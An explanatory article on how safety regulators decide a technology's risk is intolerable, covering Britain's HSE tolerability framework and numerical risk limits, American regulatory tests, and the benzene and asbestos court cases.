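# How regulators decide a technology's risk has become intolerable

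## What does it mean to call a risk intolerable?

Regulators of dangerous technologies, such as safety inspectorates, medicines agencies and aviation authorities, spend most of their effort getting firms to reduce risks. Occasionally they decide that nobody may run the plant, sell the chemical or fly the aircraft, at least in its present state. British safety regulators call a risk that has reached this point "intolerable" or "unacceptable". American law uses several other phrases, each with a different test. Governments and AI developers now face the same kind of decision about AI systems.

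### Acceptable, tolerable, intolerable

The British vocabulary came out of a dispute over nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace and industrial safety, publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should have to tolerate. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) and revised it in 1992 after a second inquiry. HSE recalled that until then experts had tended to treat the size of industrial risks as a matter for themselves, and some thought that public discussion would only provoke objections.

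HSE defined a risk as the probability that a stated bad event will happen within a stated period, or as the result of a stated situation. A risk therefore has at least two parts, a chance and a harm, and one number can't describe both. People blur the two in everyday speech. A spectator who calls it risky for a horse to gallop at a high fence usually means that a fall would be nasty, and may think a fall quite unlikely. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which extended the nuclear scheme to industry in general, defines a hazard as anything with the potential to do harm, and the risk as the chance that it will harm somebody. A flammable liquid is always a hazard, but the risk depends on how much of it a firm keeps, how the firm stores it and who works nearby.

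HSE then separated three judgements that people tend to run together:

- A risk is acceptable if people will take it more or less as it stands.
- A risk is tolerable if people will live with it for the sake of some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it properly. They do not dismiss it as negligible, and they expect the operator to keep it under review and bring it down further when possible.
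- A risk is intolerable if no ordinary circumstances could justify it. The benefits drop out of the argument.

HSE uses "unacceptable" to mean intolerable, so a risk that is not acceptable is not necessarily "unacceptable". Most activities in the nuclear industry fall between the two, according to *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), the current statement of the framework by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE.

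An operator must reduce a tolerable risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It may refuse a further safeguard only if the money, time and trouble involved are grossly out of proportion to the reduction in risk. If the risk is intolerable, the operator cannot use cost as a defence. HSE wrote that in the more serious cases firms must meet the basic standard even if doing so puts them out of business. HSE also expressed the boundaries of tolerable risk as yearly chances of death, though it meant the figures as guidelines.

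HSE explained in 2001 that a risk can be intolerable for either of two reasons. In some cases the danger is so high and so hard to control that nobody could trust any safeguard to work. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine in 1967 for this reason. The compound is a potent carcinogen, and it passes so easily from solid to vapour that workers can hardly avoid it. In other cases experts may think the safeguards are adequate, but the public, through democratic and regulatory channels, disagrees or doubts that anyone should run the risk at all. HSE's example was the rule that keeps people under 18 out of certain jobs in lead smelting and battery making. HSE could find very few examples of either kind.

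Regulators sometimes allow a risk to continue even after judging it intolerable. HSE made an exception for "exceptional reasons", and accepted that rescuers may briefly face intolerable risks to save lives. Some old stores of nuclear material hold a large hazard that nobody can simply switch off, so ONR expects the operator to cut the risk as fast as possible while the site keeps running. ONR also says that no legal duty requires a risk to be tolerable. The legal duty is to do what is reasonably practicable, and tolerability is a policy that inspectors use to decide where to look and how hard to press operators. An inspector who finds a risk intolerable still needs a separate legal power to stop it.

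Who should decide which risks are tolerable is again in dispute. A taskforce set up by the prime minister has called on the government itself to define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress had assessed some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions as more than 90 days late by the end of September 2026.

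### Three kinds of criterion

Regulators need a reason to put any such line in one place and not another. HSE drew on research into how health, safety and environmental regulators decide, and sorted their criteria into three "pure" kinds.

An equity criterion starts from the premise that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. The regulator therefore fixes a maximum risk that nobody may exceed, whatever others stand to gain. The legal limit on a worker's radiation dose is an example. But regulators who must guarantee protection to everyone tend to reason from worst cases that bear little resemblance to real life. They then systematically overestimate the risk, alarm people needlessly, or impose very large costs for small gains.

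A utility criterion compares the cost of a safeguard with the value of the harm it prevents. Regulators can weight the comparison towards safety, as the British "gross disproportion" test does. ONR has no formula for this, but for high risks its starting point is a factor of 10, so a safeguard that prevents £1 million of harm would have to cost something like £10 million before the operator could refuse it. HSE criticised using utility alone because it leaves out ethical objections, including the view that some hazards are simply wrong to create, and because it sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit can justify any risk.

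An activity meets a technology criterion as long as its operator uses the best available controls. This is easy to check, but it takes no account of cost or benefit, and HSE pointed out that a furniture maker would have to keep its workshop as clean as a medicines factory. The more important problem for bans is that an activity can meet the criterion even if the best available controls leave people in great danger.

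HSE's framework combines all three criteria. Equity governs the intolerable region, utility is the main criterion below it, and good technical practice counts everywhere. This explains why the two sides in arguments about a ban often address different questions. A firm may defend its product by listing the benefits, but if the risk really is intolerable, the regulator is no longer weighing benefits against risk.

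### One person or many

A risk figure means little unless one knows whose risk it is. HSE gave the example of hang-gliding, where the chance of dying is minute when averaged over the whole country, but that average is useless to people who hang-glide. Individual risk is the yearly chance that a particular exposed person comes to harm. In practice, assessors use a hypothetical person, such as someone who lives at the site boundary or a healthy worker who does exactly forty hours a week. Otherwise, an employer could keep each worker's exposure low by dismissing and replacing staff.

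Societal risk is the chance of an event that harms many people at once. Suppose two plants each have 1,000 neighbours. One has an accident every thousand years that kills a single neighbour at random, while the other has an accident every million years that kills all of them. At both plants, each neighbour's chance of death is one in a million a year, and the expected toll is 0.001 deaths a year. Yet few people would find the two plants equally tolerable. HSE thought this reaction reasonable, because a disaster also destroys property, makes land unusable and reduces confidence in the authorities.

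In principle, regulators could combine all of this into one number by multiplying the harm from each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. They could then weigh the total, which HSE called "detriment", against the benefits. HSE doubted that anyone could do this properly, since it means measuring lives and political shock in the same unit, and preferred a table listing each outcome with its probability.

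"Societal concerns" is a broader term still, covering unfairness, harm to children and loss of trust. These concerns can arise even when the risk is tiny. In the late 1990s the average Briton's chance of dying from a gas accident was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, low enough that HSE would usually have left it alone. HSE took firm enforcement action anyway, because some landlords were saving money on safety checks and putting their tenants at risk.

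### Who has to prove it

Evidence about a dangerous technology is usually incomplete, so the burden of proof matters a lot. A gap in the evidence keeps a product off the market if the producer bears that burden, but the product stays on sale if the regulator does.

Throughout a nuclear plant's life, British law requires the operator to show that it is safe. Nobody may start building a plant without a licence, and the operator has to write a safety case that satisfies the inspectors. HSE described how each reactor, once running, shut down periodically for inspection and could not restart without consent. The operator also had to justify running it past an agreed age. An old plant can therefore close without anyone declaring its risk intolerable, if its owner decides that the next round of improvements would cost too much.

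American chemicals law treats new substances differently from those already on the market. For a new substance, the U.S. Code requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the maker's notice and determine the substance's risk within a set period. For a substance already in use, the EPA has to justify restricting it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the agency has three years to complete a risk evaluation and, if it finds the risk unreasonable, two more to publish a final rule. Extensions can bring the total to seven years. Sales can continue in the meantime unless the agency goes to court over an urgent danger.

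### Four phrases that ask different questions

The EPA must decide whether a chemical presents an "unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". Before Congress reformed the law in 2016, the agency had to balance the danger against costs and other considerations, as the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund (2015) explained. Congress kept the phrase, but the EPA must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs. It considers costs, benefits and the availability of substitutes afterwards, when it chooses among remedies, and the remedy must still go far enough to remove the unreasonable risk.

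The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls a product or practice an "imminent hazard" when it is so threatening that it should not continue even while a formal hearing takes place. The agency can do so before anyone has been hurt. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions*, the head of the agency considers how many injuries to expect and their type, severity and duration.

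In aviation, the term is "unsafe condition". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a binding order, called an airworthiness directive, when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and thinks the same condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives* lists only these two criteria, with no separate step for weighing the benefits of flying. A review board inside the agency makes the finding for American products, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*.

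The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a list of communications equipment that poses an "unacceptable risk to the national security of the United States", but it does not judge the risk itself. The U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* requires it to rely exclusively on the determinations of other specified bodies, and then to check whether the equipment can do things such as reroute users' data or let someone disrupt a network remotely. Probability plays no visible part in this process. ONR gives a reason why security judgements tend to be made this way: the threat comes from an intelligent adversary who plans, and failure rates do not describe how such a person behaves. ONR therefore judges nuclear security qualitatively and reserves its tolerability framework for safety.

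A chemical that causes cancer after thirty years may pose an unreasonable risk without being an imminent hazard. A crack that could occur in only one aircraft is dangerous but does not meet the test for a directive. A router with no known defect can pose an unacceptable risk because of where it was made. Legislators sometimes combine the phrases. Another part of the U.S. Code, on chemicals, defines an "imminently hazardous" substance as one whose risk of serious or widespread injury is both imminent and unreasonable.

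### What can follow

Strong words do not reliably lead to strong measures. "Unsafe condition" sounds mild, yet an airline that ignores the resulting directive breaks the law on every flight. Some graver-sounding declarations bind nobody. The acts open to a regulator run roughly as follows:

- Advice. HSE advises planning authorities against allowing new housing too close to chemical plants, but it is the authority that grants or refuses permission. A cyber security agency's warning about AI-generated code is advice too.
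- Restriction. The product stays on the market under conditions. The EPA can cap the amount of a chemical that firms make, forbid particular uses or concentrations, or insist on warning labels, and its rules are binding.
- Suspension. The activity stops until someone fixes the problem. ONR can order a nuclear site to cease an operation. Under some airworthiness directives an aircraft stays on the ground until its repair, though the FAA may permit one flight to the workshop.
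- Recall. The firm takes back or corrects what it has already sold. The FDA grades recalls from Class I, the most serious, to Class III, under the Code of Federal Regulations. But its general recall rules carry the heading "guidance" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), and they deal with recalls that a firm starts itself or that the FDA requests. The EPA, by contrast, can order a chemical's makers to replace it or buy it back.
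- Ban. Nobody may make or use the thing, as with 2-naphthylamine, or nobody may use it for a given purpose.
- Designation. An official act names a company or a class of product as a security risk, and legal consequences follow from the name.

The effect of a designation depends on the law behind it. In March 2026 the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced routers to its Covered List because an interagency body had determined that they pose an unacceptable risk. In July it did the same for foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices, according to a later FCC notice (2026). The router listing prevents new models from getting the approval they need for sale unless the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security grants an exception. Models that already had approval may still be sold and used, and may receive software updates until at least March 2027, according to Mondaq's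 *FCC Expands Covered List to Include Foreign Manufactured Consumer Routers*.

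## How did British safety regulators put a number on intolerable risk?

Engineers cannot design a plant to avoid "intolerable" risk without knowing what level of risk counts as intolerable. HSE gave its first figures in the document that followed the Sizewell inquiry. It revised them in 1992, after Michael Barnes QC held the next inquiry, into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point. HSE extended the figures to other industries in 2001, after consulting on the text. HSE reported that none of the roughly 150 responses named an industry where the criteria would cause difficulties.

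### The limit for workers

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) based its limit on the risks that people already ran at work. It found that a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. HSE counted offshore oil workers, miners at the coal face and roofers among the riskier groups. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, ran a higher risk. HSE therefore treated a risk above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for all but fairly exceptional groups.

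This derivation treats the risks that miners and roofers faced as risks they had agreed to, although many of them may have had little choice of work. The statistics also had gaps, as HSE admitted.

Using the figure in a nuclear plant means converting it into a radiation dose. HSE put the chance of a fatal cancer at 5 in 100,000 for each millisievert, the usual unit of dose. A worker who receives 20 millisieverts in a year therefore faces a risk of 20 × 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 1,000. New official guidance at the time limited workers to the same dose, because international experts had raised their estimates of the harm from radiation. The legal limit was still 50 millisieverts, a risk of 1 in 400 on the new estimates. Doses that the authorities had recently treated as tolerable thus became intolerable because the science changed. In practice, the average worker at a nuclear power station received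 about 1 millisievert a year, a risk of 1 in 20,000.

A cancer caused by radiation typically shortens its victim's life by about 15 years, and a fatal accident by about 35. HSE counted both simply as deaths, and acknowledged that this makes radiation look worse than it is.

### The limits for everyone else

HSE set the limit for members of the public at a tenth of the workers' figure, so that nobody would face a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 from any large industrial plant. Workers know about the risks of their job and have some choice about running them, whereas a plant's neighbours have no such choice and include people who are unusually vulnerable. These differences explain why the public limit should be lower, but HSE offered no calculation for the factor of ten and wrote only that a gap of at least that size seemed clear. For comparison, it noted that 1 in 10,000 was about the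 average chance of dying in a traffic accident.

HSE also set a lower boundary, a 1 in a million risk of death a year, for workers and public alike. Below it, a risk is "broadly acceptable" and regulators need not normally press for costly improvements, though the operator must still take any reasonably practicable precaution, however low the risk. HSE compared this level of risk with the chance of being electrocuted at home, and with the chance of picking a given grain from a pound of sugar. In 2001 HSE added that people live with a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so an extra 1 in a million makes almost no difference.

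### The Hinkley Point proposals

Barnes proposed stricter limits of 1 in 100,000 a year for any member of the public and 1 in 5,000 for the average worker at a plant.

HSE accepted the first figure, 1 in 100,000, for new nuclear stations only. It argued that Barnes had been describing what would make Hinkley Point acceptable to him, not setting a rule for every plant in the country. The limit for industry in general stayed at 1 in 10,000. HSE made 1 in 100,000 a "benchmark" that new nuclear stations should generally meet, because it thought they could broadly achieve it. Old stations did not have to meet it. HSE still expected that a handful of people near a new station might face a risk slightly above the benchmark.

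The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) rejected the second figure, an average, as a test of tolerability because averages are easy to change. If a company includes contractors or staff who never work with radiation in the calculation, the average risk falls although nobody is safer. HSE suggested that managers use the figure as an internal check instead.

An old plant may therefore keep running at a risk that HSE would not want from a new one. HSE applies similar reasoning to planning advice. It advises against most significant housing developments near chemical plants if a resident's risk would exceed 10 in a million a year, which is ten times stricter than the limit for people who already live beside a plant. HSE reasons that refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with altering an existing site. Cost thus influenced where HSE set its thresholds, although an operator whose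 plant exceeds the limit can't use cost as a justification.

### Estimating the risk of a plant

A limit is only useful if someone can estimate the risk it applies to. There is little direct experience of rare accidents, so engineers list everything that could go wrong, trace each sequence of failures and multiply the probabilities. In a simplified example from HSE, the main pumps feeding water to a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years, and the automatic shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. The chance of both failing together is 1 in 10 million a year, which HSE would consider remote enough.

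Multiplying the probabilities of two failures works only if the failures are independent. A single power cut might disable two emergency pumps at once, so an assessor may insist that one of them run on steam. Human error is even harder to include in the calculation. HSE judged that in a well-designed system it would raise the probability of a large release by less than a factor of ten. Software was also a problem, because nobody can test a complex program on every possible input. In 1992 the best reliability anyone could justifiably claim for software was one failure in 10,000 demands, and HSE insisted that modern nuclear plants back up their computers with simpler, hard-wired systems.

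HSE warned readers not to take a calculated figure such as 1 in a million literally. An estimate that may be several times too high or too low can show that a plant's risk is far below a limit, but it can't show which side of the limit a plant is on when the two are close.

### Canvey Island and the limit for disasters

The limits described so far cover the risk to one person. For accidents that could kill many people at once, HSE based its benchmark on a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where a large complex of petrochemical installations stood close to homes. HSE had studied the chance of a major accident there, and the operators made improvements. HSE calculated that these had reduced the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 deaths or serious injuries to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the findings and, according to HSE, ministers judged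 the remaining risk just tolerable.

In 1992 HSE compared Canvey with the Thames Barrier, whose designers had to keep the chance of a flood tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE suggested that 1 in 1,000 a year was perhaps the highest risk society would tolerate for a major disaster it could hardly avoid, and that people might reasonably demand a lower risk where they had a choice, as with nuclear power.

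In 2001, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical works beside a housing estate. HSE cautioned that it may not suit burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

An official committee on the transport of dangerous substances had also started from Canvey, but HSE reported in 1992 that the committee had set its limit at 500 deaths for the same frequency of 1 in 5,000. HSE did not explain the change to 50 when it stated the new limit. It did say the new limit was meant particularly for hazards that society has some choice about accepting, which may partly explain the change.

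One point does not tell a regulator what to do about an accident of a different size. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major hazard sites, extended it by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this gives a straight line with a slope of −1:

tolerable frequency of N or more deaths = (1 in 5,000) × (50 ÷ N)

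For 500 deaths, the limit is one tenth of 1 in 5,000, or 1 in 50,000 a year. A plant where an accident of that size might happen once in 20,000 years would exceed this limit, though it would have passed the transport committee's test comfortably.

The result depends heavily on the assumed slope. With a slope of −1, one accident with 500 deaths counts the same as ten accidents with 50 deaths each. A regulator that believes society dreads very large disasters more than that can choose a steeper line. With a slope of −2, the limit for 500 deaths would be 1 in 500,000 a year. HSE preferred not to build in such an aversion because recent research had questioned it.

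The disaster limit has also had less force than the limits for individuals. In the same guidance, HSE called risks above the line "uncomfortably high" rather than "intolerable", and its policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were purely societal. It asked operators to make cheap or reasonably priced improvements voluntarily, and hoped they would make larger ones when they replaced old plant. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* still told inspectors to consider both individual and societal risk when judging whether a safeguard was worth its cost.

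### What "reasonably practicable" means

Most of the framework's practical effect comes from the duty to reduce risks that are already below the limit. How far employers must reduce them depends on a test of "gross disproportion", which comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). In HSE's summary of the judgment, the risk is weighed against the sacrifice needed to avert it, and the employer must prove that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. A safeguard is therefore still compulsory if the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the benefit.

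The guidance for major hazard sites turned this into two questions for the operator: what more could I do, and why have I not done it? HSE thought only a minority of operators could truthfully answer the first question with "nothing, short of closing the plant".

The second question sometimes requires arithmetic. Suppose that 50 workers each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, and that a new safeguard would halve that risk for 20 years. The safeguard would prevent 50 × 1/20,000 × 20 = 0.05 deaths on average. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so the benefit is worth £50,000, leaving aside any adjustment for time. The £1 million figure means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and isn't the price of a life. HSE doubled the figure for deaths from cancer.

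The operator must install the safeguard if it costs £40,000. Whether it must do so at £200,000 depends on what counts as gross disproportion, and the courts have never given a number. HSE assumed that the ratio of cost to benefit should be at least 1 and should rise as the risk approaches the intolerable limit. It mentioned 10 as a suggested maximum, which would oblige the operator to spend up to £500,000, but said it was unclear how the ratio should rise from 1 to 10. HSE does not count an operator's ability to pay as a legitimate factor.

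Inspectors usually don't need this calculation. HSE expects firms to follow established good practice whatever the estimated risk, and says this is enough to control the danger in most cases. If good practice is to fit a guard to a machine, the firm must fit one even if someone uses the machine for only a few minutes.

### Limits that rarely bite

HSE wrote that the limits for individual risk "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work, 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, including offshore oil and gas, 1 in 21,438 in construction, and 1 in 388,565 in services. The highest of these rates was about one-thirteenth of the limit for workers. HSE explained that it had derived the limits from the activities that are hardest to control, and that most British industries do much better. It also found that a risk high enough to breach the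 limits usually causes public concern too, and that this concern often matters far more in the decision.

The average risk of death at work is still far below the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE recorded 126 workplace deaths in Great Britain in 2025/26, according to Scottish Legal News' *Great Britain remains among safest places to work as 126 workplace deaths recorded*. At the limit, a workforce of only 126,000 would have that many deaths.

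These comparisons make the framework look slightly better than it is. An average for a whole industry can hide a small group of workers near or above the limit, the same objection HSE had made to Barnes's average. The statistics also capture accidents much better than slow diseases. HSE noted in 1992 that many thousands of people had died early because of exposure to asbestos at work years before, and that it is often hard to link a cancer death to a particular job.

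For substances such as asbestos and lead, HSE has long combined a fixed exposure limit with a duty to reduce exposure as far below it as is reasonably practicable. A recent review of the asbestos limit shows that HSE relies mainly on the duty. After the European Union lowered its limit, HSE considered whether Britain should do the same. It found no clear evidence that going below the existing 0.1 fibres per millilitre of air would reduce exposure or improve health, according to the law firm Gordons' *HSE publishes asbestos control limit review* (2026). HSE (2025) reported that contractors and other specialists already plan most asbestos work to stay well below the limit, and argued that training, site discipline and enforcement matter more. This is consistent with the claim that limits rarely change what firms do, although part of the evidence came from the industry that the limit regulates.

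### What HSE has actually banned

The numerical limits don't appear in any of the examples of bans that HSE gave in 2001, which suggests that the limits didn't decide which activities were intolerable.

Two of these concern substances that are very hard to control, including the carcinogen 2-naphthylamine. HSE's governing commission later reviewed the 1967 ban on 2-naphthylamine and kept it because it judged that, given good practice in using alternatives, controlling the risk would take disproportionate effort.

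The other substance was raw lead in pottery glazes, which had poisoned an unacceptable number of workers. Manufacturers developed glazes with less lead, or melted the lead compounds into glass and ground it up, so that the body absorbs much less of the metal. The law required these safer glazes only after potters had adopted them. The industry carried on, and by 2001 very few of its workers had enough lead in their blood to be suspended from lead work.

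The availability of alternatives mattered in both cases. This doesn't quite fit the definition of an intolerable risk as one that no benefit can justify, because a substance with a good substitute offers little benefit. HSE's examples don't show what it would do about an equally dangerous substance that industry could not replace.

The third example, the ban on under-18s in certain lead work, rests on public attitudes. The 1998 regulations also exclude women able to bear children, but for a medical reason, because lead harms a foetus more readily than an adult. For young people, HSE relied on long-standing ethical restrictions and on a public consultation in which people were still concerned about them doing this work, rather than on any estimate of their risk of death.

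HSE said bans are rare because technology can now control most risks and because regulators can often reassure the public with progressively stricter rules, ending with a licensing system. A ban can also come too late to eliminate a risk. Asbestos, for example, is already in many buildings, so somebody has to remove it before demolition.

### Misuse and review

Companies use HSE's figures far more often than HSE does, because they set their own targets when deciding which safety systems to install. The safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) reported in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that companies often get this wrong. They looked mainly at a common method in which engineers take one possible accident, estimate how often it would get past all the existing safeguards, and add another safeguard if the estimate exceeds the target.

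The limit on one person's risk doesn't depend on how many others are in danger. The usual mistake is to confuse individual risk with group risk. Some companies reason that if one person may face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, ten people may each face only 1 in a million. Stanley and colleagues gave an example in which the group with more deaths has the lower individual risk. An accident would kill six of the thirty operators who share the shifts and four of the eight maintenance technicians. If it happens, each operator has a 1 in 5 chance of dying and each technician a 1 in 2 chance.

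Companies can also forget that HSE's limits cover all the hazards a person faces, or a whole site, while their own calculation covers a single accident. The usual remedy is to make the target ten times stricter, on the rough assumption that about ten such accidents are possible at a site.

As a result, Stanley and colleagues found similar plants with similar hazards using targets sometimes orders of magnitude apart. Some companies may be under-protected, while others pay for safety systems they do not need. In a few cases several errors cancelled out, so the corrected answer was close to the original. The paper draws on the authors' consulting work and does not measure how common each mistake is, but it cites an earlier HSE report that also found companies' justifications for their targets generally poor.

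In June 2025 HSE said it was reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors and moving the tolerability framework onto web pages. It said it did not intend to change the principles. HSE has also withdrawn the guidance for major hazard sites that extended the 50-death limit to accidents of other sizes. ONR still treats tolerability as central to its own framework and says its document does not replace HSE's.

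## How much proof do courts demand before a regulator can ban a substance?

Under British law, operators are expected to show that their plants are safe. In the United States, an agency usually has to prove that a substance already in use is dangerous before restricting it, and the affected companies can ask judges to check the proof. That check can be demanding. Agencies lost cases on benzene in 1980 and asbestos in 1991 even though the judges accepted that both substances cause cancer.

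### Benzene and "significant risk"

Benzene goes into motor fuels, solvents and pesticides, and heavy exposure to it can cause leukaemia. From 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace regulator, allowed up to 10 parts of benzene per million parts of workplace air (10 ppm). In 1978 it cut the limit to 1 ppm.

OSHA based its limit on a general policy for carcinogens, not on a finding that exposure at 10 ppm caused leukaemia. Unless someone proved that a level was safe, OSHA assumed that every level carried some risk, and set the limit as low as industry could manage without serious financial damage. Only one study, by Dow Chemical, offered any evidence of extra leukaemia at or below 10 ppm. It found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, against an expected 0.2, and the three had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm. The researchers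 did not regard this as proof, because all three had probably been exposed to other possible carcinogens at work, and no workers with much higher exposures had died of leukaemia.

OSHA estimated that the new limit would cost industry about $266 million for equipment, roughly $200 million in operating costs in the first year and $34 million a year after that. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene. In the refineries that produced benzene, the initial cost was $82,000 for each worker protected. The rule did not cover more than 795,000 petrol station employees.

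The Supreme Court struck the limit down by five votes to four. In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice Stevens (1980) began with the law's definition of a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe employment. He argued that something can be safe and still carry some risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore first had to find that the existing limit left workers facing a significant risk and that a change would reduce it. Without that requirement, OSHA could impose enormous costs over any of the thousands of suspected carcinogens in American workplaces, however tiny the exposure.

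Stevens also shifted the burden of proof to OSHA, which had expected industry to prove that a safe level existed. OSHA now had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm more likely than not presented a significant risk. OSHA protested that it would have to wait for workers to die. Stevens replied that it could act without scientific certainty and use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported.

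### What "one in a thousand" meant

Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, he wrote, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant and act on it. He left OSHA to decide about everything in between, a millionfold range. Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion, but OSHA has used 1 in 1,000 as a guide ever since, applying it to a working life of 45 years.

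OSHA's figure of 1 in 1,000 covers 45 years of work, whereas HSE's limit for workers is 1 in 1,000 for a single year. Spread evenly, OSHA's figure is about 1 in 45,000 a year, well inside the range that HSE calls tolerable. OSHA may start to regulate when a risk reaches its figure, but an activity should normally stop when its risk reaches HSE's limit.

OSHA might have met the test by arguing that even the industry's estimate showed a significant risk. An industry witness had estimated that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is a risk of 1 in 90,000 a year, or 1 in 2,000 over a working life, which is half the risk in Stevens's illustration. OSHA instead rejected the estimate, said that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely, and insisted on the most protective limit.

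In 1987, ten years after first trying to impose a 1 ppm limit by emergency order, OSHA issued the limit again, this time with an estimate of the risk. Extrapolating from workers with heavier exposures, it estimated that 45 years at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that 1 ppm would cut this to about 10. The estimated risk at 10 ppm was far above Stevens's illustration, and equivalent to about 2 in 1,000 a year, twice HSE's limit. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had described benzene's significant health risks as undisputed in 1986, in *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC*.

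The benzene judgment left open whether OSHA must also weigh costs against benefits. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limit on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease, without requiring this. Once OSHA has shown a significant risk, it can therefore demand whatever reduction is feasible. Some rules still fail because OSHA lacks enough evidence of a significant risk. According to a Justice Department brief, OSHA considered lower dust limits for mills that process cottonseed. Medical experts agreed that the dust was more than a nuisance and unanimously recommended health checks for the workers, but in 1985 OSHA found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower limits would substantially reduce.

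### The asbestos ban of 1989

OSHA had only wanted a stricter limit, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to remove asbestos from almost all products, and its evidence was much stronger. It started work in 1979, and a panel it appointed reviewed more than 100 studies. The EPA concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure, and in 1989 it ordered a ban in three stages. It estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives by 2000, or 148 if later benefits counted for less than immediate ones.

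Two years later the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, overturned most of the ban, mainly because the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the EPA to protect people adequately against an unreasonable risk "using the least burdensome requirements". The Act listed the agency's options, from a complete ban to milder measures such as warning labels.

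In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Smith (1991) read the law as requiring the EPA to start with the mildest option, work out its costs and benefits, and consider a stricter one only if the first would leave too much risk. The EPA had instead compared no further regulation with an end to all asbestos manufacture. It had considered five versions of a ban, which differed only in their dates. It had not calculated how many lives stricter workplace controls would save, because it believed that no exposure was entirely safe and so any milder measure would leave some risk. Smith answered that Congress had not asked for zero risk. OSHA had reasoned in much the same way about benzene, going from "no level is proven safe" to the strictest measure available.

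Smith then went through the costs of banning particular products, using the EPA's own estimates.

| Product | Lives saved by 2000 | Cost of ban | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

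These are the expensive parts of the ban. Across the whole rule, the EPA's totals come to roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved. That figure is lower mostly because of brakes and similar friction products, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives saved and cost much less per life.

The figures also stop after thirteen years. Smith criticised the EPA for this, since a 20-year-old starting work would still face asbestos for decades after that, and he refused to let the agency use the uncounted lives to justify high costs. But he quoted the costs per life from the same calculation. If most of the cost of switching materials came early, a longer calculation would have made the ban look better. Other corrections Smith wanted would have made it look worse. The EPA had based some estimates on workers doing similar jobs, and disclosed this only after the public hearings. It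 had also left out deaths caused by substitutes.

The last omission mattered most for brakes. Smith said he would have been tempted to uphold that part of the ban if the industry had disputed only the numbers of lives and dollars. But a study the EPA had commissioned raised doubts about fitting asbestos-free brakes to vehicles designed for asbestos ones. If the new brakes worked less well, road deaths might exceed the cancer deaths avoided. The EPA had left that question to the road safety agency. A ban for new vehicles, most of which already had asbestos-free brakes, seemed reasonable to Smith, but the court overturned that too because the EPA had not worked through the milder options.

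The EPA needed an even stronger case to ban products that had no substitute. The agency had argued that a ban would push companies to invent substitutes, and that the agency could grant waivers if they failed. Smith agreed that bans can encourage invention, but noted that a company seeking a waiver would have to prove that it needed one. He thought the EPA could not use waivers to shift its own burden of proof to industry.

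### What Congress changed in 2016

The court had sent the rule back for reconsideration, so the EPA was free to do the missing analysis, but it never completed a new ban under the old law. Rothschild (2024, *Harvard Environmental Law Review*) found that the agency did not try to use the Act to prohibit a chemical again after 1991, and that people long considered the Act a dead letter.

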